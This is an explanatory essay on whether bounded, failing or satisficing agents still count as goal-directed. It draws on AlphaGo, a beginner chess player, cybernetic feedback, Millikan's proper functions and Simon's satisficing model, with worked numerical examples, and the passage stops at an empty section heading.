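# Bounded and satisficing agents: whether an agent can be bad at reaching its goals and still count as goal-directed

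## Having a goal and reaching it

A bounded agent acts with limited time, knowledge or computing power. A satisficing agent takes the first option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best. Both do worse, at least sometimes, than an ideal agent with the same goal, and either may fail altogether. Whether an agent that keeps failing still has the goal is a question for philosophers of action and of biology, for psychologists who study what children and animals are trying to do, and for computer scientists who want to say what a program is aiming at.

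AlphaGo, a Go program by the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and it is natural to say that it tries to win. In *Focus*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, Adam Shimi (2020) asked whether that description still holds when AlphaGo plays AlphaZero, a later and stronger DeepMind program. AlphaGo would keep losing, but to Shimi it seemed no less directed towards winning, just as a weak human player seems to want to win as much as a strong one.

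Shimi's match is a thought experiment, but DeepMind has played similar matches. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, the intermediate program, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a world champion. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that AlphaZero won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The same version of AlphaGo could beat a world champion and still lose every game to AlphaGo Zero because the opponent was different.

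Many people hold that a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. This idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Some then add that we should be able to predict the system's success, and Shimi identified this addition as the mistake. If we treat AlphaGo as having the goal of winning, we can predict a good deal about its play even in a game that it loses, for instance that it will not spend its moves filling in its own territory.

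Some would deny that AlphaGo had a goal at all. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, ties goal-directedness to systems that maintain the conditions of their own existence, as organisms do, and denies that a target assigned by a designer is enough. On that account, AlphaGo had no goal even when it beat Lee Sedol, so the objection does not affect Shimi's point about losing. The example of a human beginner losing to a grandmaster illustrates the same point and avoids the dispute about machines.

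### Terms and a worked example

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on its situation, such as a person, an animal or a program. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* defines a goal as a state of the world that the agent tries to achieve. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. A utility function represents a goal by ranking outcomes with numbers.

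AlphaZero has an explicit policy and an explicit utility function. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a policy, which is a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of how the game will end. A search through possible continuations then improves on those probabilities. The utility function is part of the training procedure, which scores each finished game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

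The same scoring works for a person. Suppose Ruth, a chess beginner, is playing against a much better player. She has three moves to choose from and no control over what happens after her move. The chances below are invented.

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 50% | −0.3 |
| B | 10% | 70% | 20% | −0.1 |
| C | 0% | 20% | 80% | −0.8 |

The expected utility of a move is its chance of a win minus its chance of a loss. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Here the optimal policy is to play B every time, though it still loses twice as often as it wins. Ruth does worse than this. She plays B six times in ten, A three times and C once, for an average utility of −0.23. Choosing at random would average −0.4.

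Competence is how well an agent actually achieves a given goal in a given environment, so Ruth's competence in this position is −0.23. Against a weaker opponent, all the numbers would rise even if Ruth stayed the same. Capability is what she could achieve if she made full use of her abilities. If she never plays C and plays B nine times in ten when she concentrates, her capability is −0.12, and the gap between that and −0.23 comes from something other than a lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures goal-directedness by comparing competence with capability, so an agent that does its best with poor abilities can count as fully goal-directed.

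Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome, whether or not that outcome occurs. Ruth shows it by picking better moves more often than worse ones, even in the games she loses.

How badly an agent fails also depends on what it is compared with. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal agent as one that maximises the probability of reaching its goals, and a bounded agent by a failure rate, a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far the agent may fall short of the optimal one. Suppose that only a win counts as reaching the goal. Ruth's best move is then A, which gives her a 20 percent chance, so even an agent with a failure rate of zero would fail to win four games out of five. Her actual habits give her a 12 percent chance, which is three fifths of the best possible, so her failure rate is 0.4.

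In the last calculation, the best move changed from B to A because draws no longer counted. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero differ in the same way. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo Zero maximises the probability of winning, while AlphaZero maximises the expected result, including draws. A player who always chooses A is therefore perfect if the goal is to maximise the probability of winning, but rather poor, at −0.3, if the goal is to maximise the expected result. We can't judge an agent's competence without assuming a goal, so a bad result alone doesn't show whether the agent pursued that goal badly or some other goal well.

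### Reaching an end state without a goal

A system can also reach an end state reliably without having a goal. A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and it rolls back if pushed. It reaches the bottom more reliably than most chess players win their games, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

The marble posed a problem for a family of theories. The philosopher Ernest Nagel and others looked for goal-directedness in observable behaviour and settled on two signs of it. Plasticity means that a system can reach the same state by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means that it compensates for disturbances that would keep it from that state. A mammal's kidneys and muscles, which keep its blood about 90 percent water, show both, but so do the marble and a pendulum that swings to rest. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the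 task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

Nagel tried to solve this problem by also requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this requirement somewhat obscure, and Bedau shows that it is hard to make work. If it requires two independent forces that restore the system to its resting state, a pendulum with a steel bob can meet it by hanging over a magnet, since gravity and magnetism then both pull the bob back. But adding a magnet does not give the pendulum a goal.

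The marble and a chess player respond differently, though, when circumstances change. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint counts a ball in a valley as an "optimizing system", a system that tends towards a small set of end states from many starting points despite disturbances. He treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class. He then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If there is a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but a capable robot lifts it over. A tiny change to the robot's memory could also change where it takes the ball, whereas no change that small would redirect a ball rolling on its own. Ruth is more like the robot, because if her opponent blocks one line of attack, she looks for another, even if the one she finds is bad.

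Bedau also objects that these theories, which wrongly give the marble a goal, give malfunctioning systems the wrong goal. If a system's goal is whatever state it persistently settles into, then a broken thermostat that holds a room at ten degrees has ten degrees as its goal, and a beginner like Ruth who loses every game is trying to lose.

Some philosophers doubt that there is a fact about whether a system has a goal. Okasha notes that much of the older debate assumed that goals are objective features of nature, and sets out an alternative in which people project goals onto living things. In one version, talk of goals is useful without being literally true. Bedau rejects a different version of the doubt, that a system has a goal only if somebody takes an interest in its end state, because undiscovered animals have goals that nobody cares about and caring about a marble does not give it one.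 This reply is weaker against the view that talk of goals is merely useful, since such talk could prove useful for an animal nobody has seen yet. Someone who holds this view can also deny that the marble has a goal, because gravity already predicts everything it does. Researchers who probe AI models for goals also have trouble telling which systems have them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems both in attempts to infer goal-directedness from behaviour and in attempts to detect it in a model's internal states, and proposes studying how it emerges in systems of many interacting agents.

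### Why a player might lose

Suppose now that Ruth has lost a game and that an onlooker knows only the result. At least eight explanations are open.

| Explanation | How Ruth came to lose | What might have helped her win |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck or a hard environment | She played as well as anyone could have, against a grandmaster | A weaker opponent |
| Limited ability | She searched hard for the best move and could not see far enough ahead | Lessons |
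| Low effort | She would have seen the threat if she had looked for more than two seconds | A prize for winning |
| False belief | She thought that pawns capture straight ahead, and planned on it | The correct rule |
| A low standard | She took the first move that did not lose a piece, and a better one was there | A higher standard |
| Noise | She settled on the right move and picked up the wrong piece | A board that asks her to confirm each move |
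| A different goal | She was letting her little brother win | An opponent she wanted to beat |
| No goal | She pushed pieces about while talking on the telephone | Some interest in the result |

Bad luck, weak play, laziness, errors and slips of the hand don't stop Ruth from having the goal of winning. She doesn't have that goal if she is humouring her brother or idly moving pieces. The case where she has a low standard is harder to classify, because one could say either that she wanted to win and settled for a decent move, or that she only wanted a decent move.

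Several of these explanations can account for the same game. Commenting on Shimi's post, the researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan described modelling agents as planners that search for a route to their goal and stop when a budget runs out. The model separates how well the planner judges which positions are promising, which corresponds roughly to competence, from how long it searches, which corresponds roughly to effort. A planner with good judgement and a small budget may find the same move as one with bad judgement and a large budget. AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading chess program of the time, were both plainly playing to win, and they are an extreme example of this trade-off. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of their hundred games.

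One game is therefore very weak evidence. The right-hand column of the table suggests that we could get better evidence by changing one thing, such as the prize or the opponent, and seeing whether the play changes with it. Even then, the result would need careful interpretation, since a prize might make Ruth try harder or might give her a new goal.

### Degrees and a minimum

If the definition of goal-directedness doesn't require success, two questions remain. One is whether goal-directedness comes in degrees. Ruth chose the best of her three moves 60 percent of the time. Another player might choose it 34 percent of the time and each of the others 33 percent. An observer would need thousands of games to detect that difference. It isn't obvious whether this player has the goal of winning to a very slight degree, has it fully but pursues it very noisily, or doesn't have it. Shimi thinks of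 goal-directedness as a scale. He proposes a measure, called focus, of the extent to which a system is trying to reach a goal, separate from how well it succeeds.

The other question is whether an agent needs some minimum of success to have a goal at all. Shimi allows that it might, because if a player is bad enough, it becomes debatable whether they are trying to win. The training of AlphaGo Zero shows why a cut-off would be hard to set. The program started from random play and improved by playing against itself, and *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that a new version replaced the old one only if it won 55 percent of their games. This produced a long series of versions, all trained to win at Go, most of which lose to later ones. The first version played at random, which nobody would call trying to win. The last was stronger than any human, but no single version looks like the first to have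 the goal of winning.

Part of the difficulty may be that a minimum level of success could be required either for having a goal or for an observer to recognise it. Okasha criticises Nagel for a similar confusion between what makes a process goal-directed and how an observer can tell that it is. An observer may need to see a player do something right before having any reason to think she wants to win, but she could have wanted to win before then. Another commenter on Shimi's post gave the example of a player who cannot learn the rules, so that knowing she wants to win helps us predict little except that she will keep playing. People who equate having a goal with being predictable from it will say that she barely has one, while others will say that she has the goal but observers cannot see it.

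The answer matters because an agent that fails for lack of ability may succeed once it gains that ability, while an agent without the goal will not. To find out which it is, the same commenter suggested showing the agent a better way and seeing whether it uses it. For example, a strong chess program could show Ruth the best move on each turn. If she has been trying to win all along, she will start winning at once. If she was letting her brother win, she will know which moves to avoid, and if she never cared about the result, she will probably ignore the advice.

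## Aiming at something that is never reached

Showing Ruth a better move tests her goal only because she can understand advice and act on it. Several older accounts of purpose don't require this ability. They identify goals by how a system moves or how it came to exist, so they apply to kidneys, sperm and torpedoes as well as chess players. They also don't depend on whether treating a system as rational helps anyone predict it.

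### Feedback from a target

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) offers a definition of purpose that covers both machines and animals. Behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the system stands in a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. For a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, the final condition is contact with a ship. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock has none in this sense, because its hands move in an orderly way without heading for any particular final condition.

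The definition covers only a system's inputs and outputs, not what the system is made of. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt, recounted in Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

On this account, negative feedback steers a purposeful system, meaning that the system's distance from its goal controls what it does next. For example, a torpedo that follows sound picks up a ship's engines on its left, turns left until the noise is straight ahead, and turns again if the ship changes course. Rosenblueth and colleagues think that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time, but they allow that the signal may stop early. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog so fast that it cannot use sight to correct the movement once the strike has begun.

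The definition mentions a final condition, but some of the systems the paper gives as examples never reach it. A machine that steers towards a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal from the other side, and then turn too far back. The swings grow until the machine misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, which helps control movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They count both as purposeful, so a system can miss every time and still have a purpose, provided that its error relative to the target controls its movements.

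### When the target does not exist

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked this account in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, which also printed a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener and Taylor's rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he objected to nearly everything in their paper, even the statement that a system may reach a final condition.

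Later critics developed the objection that people and animals often pursue things that are not there. In *Teleology*, the philosopher Matthew Tugby traces this objection to Taylor's rejoinder and gives the example of scientists searching for a chemical element that they have no hope of finding. The definition of purpose might still fit this case, since we can interpret the scientists as directed towards a condition that will never come about. The case is a stronger objection to the claim about feedback, because an element that does not exist sends no signals.

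One could reply that the signals need not come from the target. The scientists learn from each sample that the element is not in it, and they change their search accordingly. Similarly, a thermostat set to twenty degrees receives no signal from that target. It compares the temperature of the room with the setting on its dial. But this reply relies on something inside the system that specifies the goal, and Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to define purpose without looking inside. Some later theorists accepted the consequence and said that every goal-directed system represents its goal internally, though Tugby doubts that very simple systems literally represent anything.

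The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed the objection in 1959 and again in a 1963 book. His best-known example is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat is not correcting its course towards anything. It seems to be waiting for a mouse, but a cat waiting for a bird could crouch the same way. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby gives the example of his baby son crying at night while his parents sleep through it. The boy may have wanted milk, a cuddle or to play.

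If a theory identifies goals with patterns of behaviour, and the baby's behaviour fits three goals equally well, then on that theory no fact makes one of them his goal. This is a deeper problem than an observer lacking the evidence to choose between milk and a cuddle. If his parents had woken up and fed him, and he had then stopped crying, the theory would have had some basis for choosing among the three goals, which it lacks when he fails.

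### Persistence and plasticity

Nagel and another philosopher, R. B. Braithwaite, relied on plasticity and persistence, which are broader patterns of behaviour than a single movement and which even the marble in the bowl shows. Nagel also worked out a formal version, in which a variable describes each part of a system in some state G. A "primary variation" is a change in one variable that would take the system out of G if all the others stayed the same. The system is directed towards G if its other parts then change in ways that keep it in G or bring it back.

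Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. Someone opens a window, which would cool the room to 14 if nothing else changed. This is a primary variation. The thermostat turns on the heater, and the room returns to 20. If the heater can do this when it is 5 degrees outside but not when it is 10 below zero, the system compensates for some primary variations but not others.

Nagel concluded that systems can be directed towards an end to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how wide a range of variations they can cope with. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock have developed this idea more recently. Their paper *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024) opens by warning against the urge to divide things in two where little is gained by it. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, we no longer need a rule that excludes the marble in the bowl. Tugby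 suggests we might count it as goal-directed to a low degree, since it finds its way back only from inside the bowl, while a homing missile can follow its target across the sky.

However, the range of disturbances that a system can overcome depends partly on how powerful it is. With a stronger heater, the same thermostat would hold 20 degrees on colder days, and would therefore count as more goal-directed on this measure. By the same reasoning, a grandmaster would count as more directed towards winning than Ruth, because the grandmaster can win from more positions and against more opponents. This range may be useful to measure, but it is close to competence, which Shimi wanted to keep separate from how much a system is trying.

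Of the two signs of goal-directedness, only plasticity requires a system to reach its goal, at least sometimes. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different paths. A system is persistent if it corrects for disturbances in a way that keeps it on its path towards the outcome. A theory that didn't require plasticity could therefore count a missile as goal-directed during its flight, even if it then missed its target.

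But it is hard to say what makes behaviour a path towards an outcome that never happens. One answer is that similar behaviour has led to that outcome on other occasions. If a falcon misses a pigeon today, we can still say it was after the pigeon, because falcons that fly this way often catch one. The philosopher Lowell Nissen described such theories as relying on "trial and success". They can explain an individual failure, and perhaps even Ruth's unbroken run of losses, since other beginners who play as she does sometimes win. But they cannot explain a goal that nobody has ever reached, such as turning lead into gold by heating and mixing it, which many alchemists spent their lives trying to do.

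### What the system would have done

A defender of Braithwaite and Nagel can avoid relying on past success by considering what the system would have done if things had been different. If a mouse had come out of the hole, the cat would have chased it and changed direction whenever the mouse did. Nagel sometimes wrote in these terms, for instance about how the kidneys would have responded if the blood had held more water. On this version, a cat can have the goal of catching a mouse even if it spends its whole life in front of empty holes.

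Tugby collects several counterexamples, including some in which the goal disappears just when the opportunity arises. Suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would put down a plate of salmon the moment one appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse. Nissen had a similar case, in which a man wants to unlock a door but would give up if he saw that the lock looked intimidating.

In other counterexamples, a system keeps its goal but would fail to reach it under almost any conditions. The philosopher Douglas Ehring imagined a bird of prey that systematically misses the fatal spot and only wounds its victims. The bird is trying to kill them, but if we judge by what it does and would do, its goal seems to be to wound them. Tugby adds that the bird might miss because its prey casts strange, confusing shadows.

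Scheffler's cat raises the opposite difficulty. If someone had put a bowl of cream within reach, the cat would have gone after that too. So by this test, the cat seems to have the goal of getting cream, which has nothing to do with why it is crouching at a mousehole.

An obvious repair is to add that the cat would catch the mouse if its psychology stayed the same and no obstacle got in the way, but then we need to define "obstacle" without referring to the cat's goal. We cannot list everything that might come between a cat and a mouse, and if we define an obstacle as whatever keeps the cat from its goal, we need to know the goal before we can apply the definition. Tugby points out that philosophers faced the same circularity when they tried to define fragility as what a glass would do if someone struck it.

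These objections are serious for anyone who, like Nagel, hopes to define goals in purely mechanical terms, but they matter less to someone who accepts that systems have goals and wants to know whether a failing system has one. If the shadows confuse Ehring's bird, we can remove them and see whether it begins to kill. We can also block the mousehole. A cat waiting for a mouse will probably leave sooner or later, whereas its liking for cream gives it no reason to care about the hole. This test would not show whether the cat wanted a mouse or a vole, but the cat may have no preference.

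Tugby goes further and suggests that goal-directedness may be a real power of certain complex systems, as some philosophers think fragility is a real power of a glass. A glass is fragile even if it spends a century in a cupboard, and facts about what would happen if it fell follow from its fragility. Likewise, a system could be directed towards an end it never reaches. This view doesn't help us much in deciding which power the bird has, though. We would still have to watch it hunt in different conditions.

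### Functions and malfunctions

In her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan instead used a thing's history to explain what it is supposed to do, even when it doesn't or can't do it. Roughly, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this helps explain why animals survived and passed on hearts of that kind. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise did nothing to help them spread, so making it is not their function.

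On this account, a thing can have a function that it almost never performs. Millikan's example is sperm. A man releases tens of millions of them or more at a time, and normally at most one fertilises an egg. Their function is still to fertilise an egg, because the few that did so in the past are the reason sperm exist today. Success can be very rare, as long as it is frequent enough to sustain the lineage.

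Millikan's account also explains how a thing can malfunction. A heart that is too deformed to pump still has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that did, so we can call it defective. A stone has no such function, so its inability to pump blood is not a defect. Most sperm fail to find an egg without malfunctioning, since they are built and swim as their successful ancestors did but don't encounter the conditions in which those ancestors succeeded.

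The standard objection concerns things that have no such history. Imagine that molecules in a swamp came together by chance and formed an exact double of a living person. The double's heart would pump blood just as well as the original's, but on Millikan's account it would have no function, because it doesn't descend from any earlier heart. Millikan accepted this, and even said that the double would have no beliefs or intentions. Many people find that hard to believe, because the double would appear to hold conversations and ask for things as any person does.

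Millikan replied in a 1989 paper, *In Defense of Proper Functions*, that she was not trying to capture everything people ordinarily call a function. She compared her definition to the statement that water is H2O, which is a theory about what water is rather than a description of how people use the word. An imaginary liquid that looked and tasted like water would not refute that statement, and she thought an imaginary double could not show that her theory is wrong about real hearts. She also allowed new things to have functions derived from older ones. A newly invented tool has no ancestors of its own, but it can take its function from the intentions of its maker, who does have ancestors.

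This is a reasonable defence of a theory of biological function, but it is less convincing about goals. If the double of a falcon chased a pigeon across a field, turning whenever the pigeon turned, it would be odd to deny that it was trying to catch the pigeon. Tugby notes that theorists in Nagel's tradition take goal-directedness to depend on how a system is organised now, so even a system that came about by accident could have it. Conversely, a coat peg has a function but, as Tugby says, is too simple to pursue a goal. We can therefore use Millikan's theory to determine what counts as failure for a heart or a sperm, but not whether either is pursuing a goal.

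### Three failures compared

The accounts differ on three cases in which a device does not achieve the purpose it was built for. A working thermostat is set to 20 degrees, but its heater is too weak and the room stays at 8. A heat-seeking missile was chasing an aircraft that has since burned up. A broken thermostat is also set to 20, but its sensor reads ten degrees too high, so it keeps the room at 10.

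| Account | Room too cold to heat | Missile with no target | Broken thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Directed at 20 degrees | Undirected once the signal stops | Directed at 10 degrees |
| Actual arrival by several routes | Undirected in this room | Undirected | Directed at 10 degrees |
| What it would do in other conditions | Directed at 20 degrees | Directed at aircraft, and at other hot objects | Directed at 10 degrees |
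| Function taken from the maker | Should keep the room at 20, and is in working order | Should hit aircraft, and is in working order | Should keep the room at 20, and malfunctions |

The working thermostat is the easiest case to accept as goal-directed, though nothing it does in this room would prove it. The heater runs all day, just as it would if the thermostat's switch had jammed. To see the difference, we would have to warm the room to 20 degrees by some other means. Only the working thermostat would then turn the heater off.

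The missile is a harder case. Once the aircraft has gone, no signal guides the missile, and it may fly straight on. It would turn towards another aircraft if one came near, so it still has the organisation that made it chase the first. But it would also turn towards a burning flare. Tugby thinks that a missile lured away by a decoy still had the goal of destroying its real target. Its designers wanted it to do that, but it would move in the same way if they had wanted it to hit flares. The goal we can find in its behaviour is therefore probably no more specific than reaching a source of heat.

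The broken thermostat's function is to keep the room at 20 degrees, but if someone opens a window, it works to bring the room back to 10. Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a weapon that reliably hunted down people its designer never meant to harm, and that they identified its goal from what it did. It seems best to treat the thermostat the same way and say that it now has the wrong goal, judged by its function.

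We can infer the broken thermostat's goal from its behaviour without concluding that Ruth, who keeps losing, is trying to lose. That conclusion would follow only if a system's goal were whatever state it regularly ends up in. We can instead infer the goal from what the system corrects. The broken thermostat counteracts anything that would move the room away from 10 degrees, but Ruth does nothing to protect her losses, and she takes her opponent's queen if she notices it is undefended.

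## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

An agent can also fall short by stopping its search too soon, as Ruth may have done if she took the first move that did not lose a piece. "Satisficing" can mean either stopping early while pursuing a demanding goal or having only a modest goal, so it matters why the agent stopped.

### Simon's model

The economist Herbert Simon described the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists usually assumed that a chooser could rank every outcome and work out which option was best. Simon found no evidence that people make these calculations, or even can, when a choice is at all complicated. He wanted a model of rational choice that suited the information and computing power organisms actually have.

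In Simon's model, the agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the boundary between them is its aspiration level. It examines options one at a time, takes the first satisfactory one and stops. This level rises if the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls if it has trouble finding any, so an agent that starts out too demanding will usually find something acceptable eventually.

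Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at once, because he has to accept or refuse each one before the next arrives. If several acceptable offers come on the same day, he takes the highest.

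Simon thought that chess players choose moves in much the same way. He estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. A player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without looking for another, and loses nothing, since any mate wins the game.

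An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can lower its standard, or keep it and look for more options. Simon calls an agent more persistent the more it keeps looking instead of lowering its standard. This resembles persistence in Nagel's sense, since the agent keeps the same goal and changes how it pursues it. We can therefore learn more about an agent's goal from how it responds to failure than from the failure itself.

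In a 1956 sequel, Simon wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize". That paper was about the environment, which Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts among the most important factors in Simon's account of bounded rationality. An animal following a rule that feeds it well where food is plentiful may starve where food is scarce.

### Selling a bicycle

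Suppose Ruth is selling her old bicycle. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount between £0 and £100, and costs her £2 to obtain. She sets a threshold and accepts the first offer that reaches it.

With a threshold of t, she accepts a fraction 1 − t of offers, so she needs 1/(1 − t) offers on average. The price she accepts averages (1 + t)/2. Her net return is therefore (1 + t)/2 − 0.02/(1 − t).

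| Threshold | Average number of offers | Average price | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (takes the first offer) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

To find the best threshold, suppose that Ruth has an offer of exactly t. The next offer will beat it with probability 1 − t, and by (1 − t)/2 on average if it does, so one more offer is worth (1 − t)²/2 to her. The best threshold is the value of t at which this equals the cost of 0.02, which gives t = 1 − √(2 × 0.02) = 0.8. Her net return at this threshold is also 0.8. Simon derived the general rule in an appendix, showing that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and carrying on.

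If Ruth settles for 0.6, she nets 0.05 less than she would with the best policy, but she still gets 84 percent of the possible improvement over taking the first offer. Someone who ignored the price and tossed a coin over each offer would net 0.46. Ruth falls short of the best, but she is far from aimless. Higher standards don't always help. If she held out for 0.98, she would spend more on finding offers than the bicycle brought in.

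To calculate the threshold of 0.8, Ruth had to know how likely each price was. Simon points out that a seller needs almost complete information about future offers to do this. A seller without it can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. Suppose Ruth starts at 0.95 and lowers her threshold by 0.05 after each refusal. If the offers are 0.35, 0.83, 0.62 and 0.86, she takes the fourth and nets 0.78. If she had known the odds, she would have taken the second and netted 0.79.

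### Stopping because search is costly

Some people use "satisficing" for any policy of stopping when further search isn't worthwhile. In that sense, Ruth satisfices when she uses the threshold of 0.8, even though she is maximising her net return.

In *Rationality within Reason*, David Schmidtz (1992) thinks that this is a subtle kind of optimising. The optimiser stops when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by the gain from finding it, is less than what she would lose by looking. The satisficer stops because what she has is good enough. With an offer of 0.6, Ruth has a 0.4 chance of doing better next time, by 0.2 on average. An optimiser in her position would carry on, because she would expect to gain 0.08 from another offer and lose only 0.02 by waiting for it.

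It is hard to tell by watching Ruth whether she is a satisficer or an optimiser, because a threshold of 0.6 would be optimal if each offer cost 0.08. She might be an optimiser who finds dealing with callers four times as tiresome as we had assumed. We could find out by lowering the cost of each offer. If the full cost fell to a quarter of its previous level, an optimiser would immediately raise her threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, while a satisficer would keep hers at 0.6 until good offers began to come easily.

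Schmidtz also explains why someone who wants her life as a whole to go as well as possible would satisfice about most things in it. Looking for the best house takes time from her work and family. The less we care about the difference between a satisfactory toothpaste and the best one, the more reason we have to take the first that will do. Working out exactly when to stop comparing toothpastes might also require information that isn't worth gathering.

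He suspects that satisficing suits people who know exactly what they want, while people who know their options well may do better to look for the best one. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told him about listing the features he wanted in a house and deciding to buy the first one that had 85 percent of them. Rosenberg bought the first house he saw, which scored 85 percent.

A person who satisfices for these reasons still wants the best life she can have. Computer scientists judge programs by a related standard, bounded optimality. A program meets it if no other program could do better on the same hardware.

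### When the goal is a threshold

Suppose instead that Ruth is selling the bicycle to pay the £60 entry fee for a chess tournament, and has no use for any more money. Her utility is now 1 if she gets at least £60 and 0 if she doesn't, so she loses nothing by taking the first offer that reaches 0.6.

This goal is less demanding than getting as much money as possible, but Ruth may pursue it just as hard. If all her offers are around 0.3, she may advertise in the next town and stay up half the night answering messages. Schmidtz similarly distinguishes moderation, which concerns how much a person wants, from satisficing, which is a way of pursuing it. Someone whose idea of a satisfactory life is to be a millionaire by thirty can be a satisficer without being at all moderate.

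Some designs for AI systems include thresholds in the goal. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that steers a language model's answers as the model produces them, without retraining it. The method maximises one objective and satisfices on the others, requiring only that they reach acceptable levels. For example, it might look for the most helpful answer among those that are harmless enough. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies agents whose goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target, so exceeding the target is as much a failure as falling short of it.

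### Knowingly choosing less than the best

A more controversial claim is that someone can rationally choose an option while knowing that a better one is no harder to get. The philosopher Michael Slote defended this view in the 1980s, most fully in his book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). In one of his examples, a person has had a good lunch and isn't hungry, but would enjoy a free snack from a nearby fridge. She isn't dieting or busy, but she turns it down because she is fine as she is.

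Philip Pettit replied to Slote in 1984 that such choices are irrational. Suppose Ruth has offers of £65 and £90 in front of her, thinks £90 better all things considered, and takes £65. She has a reason to prefer £90 and none to prefer £65. The fact that £65 is good enough doesn't justify her choice, because £90 is good enough too.

Slote could answer that "I don't need any more" is an intelligible reason. Pettit's defender can reply that if the person in Slote's example values being content with what she has, declining the snack may be the best option by her own standards. If she doesn't value this, it is unclear why she declines. The dispute is therefore about whether an example can stipulate that the rejected option is better by the agent's own standards and still leave her choice looking reasonable.

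In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Thomas Hurka argues that the appeal of satisficing depends on what we think is valuable. He finds stopping at good enough very attractive if what matters is how satisfied people are, as in many of Slote's examples, but warns that a principle plausible given those values can be implausible given others. It does seem more natural to decline a snack because you are content than to decline a cure because you are already fairly healthy.

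Schmidtz takes a middle position. He finds it hard to see the point of choosing anything but the best from a complete, ranked list of options. But people usually have to search for their options, and he thinks satisficing is then a real alternative to optimising and sometimes the rational one. He agrees with Slote that a person who always tries to get the most out of every situation will suffer needless trouble and anxiety, but thinks this counts only against optimising in each part of life separately. The philosopher Michael Byron argued in 1998 that satisficing makes sense as a means to a wider end, but does not rival optimising as an account of rationality. Chris Tucker cites Pettit, Schmidtz and Byron as part of a consensus that people who don't know all their options may choose the best they know of, if it is good enough.

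A related objection in moral philosophy is aimed at satisficing consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several versions of the view and argues that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose Ruth regards £65 as good enough and bolts her door to keep out a buyer who would pay £90. If she has no other reason to do this, it is hard to believe that she wants as much money as she can get and is merely easy to satisfy.

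We could try to tell why Ruth stops at £60 by changing the situation in two ways.

| Why she stops at £60 | Offers of £65 and £90 arrive together | Offers become cheaper to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| More searching isn't worth the cost | Takes £90 | Raises her threshold at once |
| She is following Simon's rule | Takes £90 | Raises her threshold if good offers come easily |
| She only wants £60 | Either will do | Keeps her threshold |
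| She knowingly settles for less than the best | May take £65, though she thinks £90 better | May keep her threshold, though she thinks it too low |

### Could a satisficer become a maximiser?

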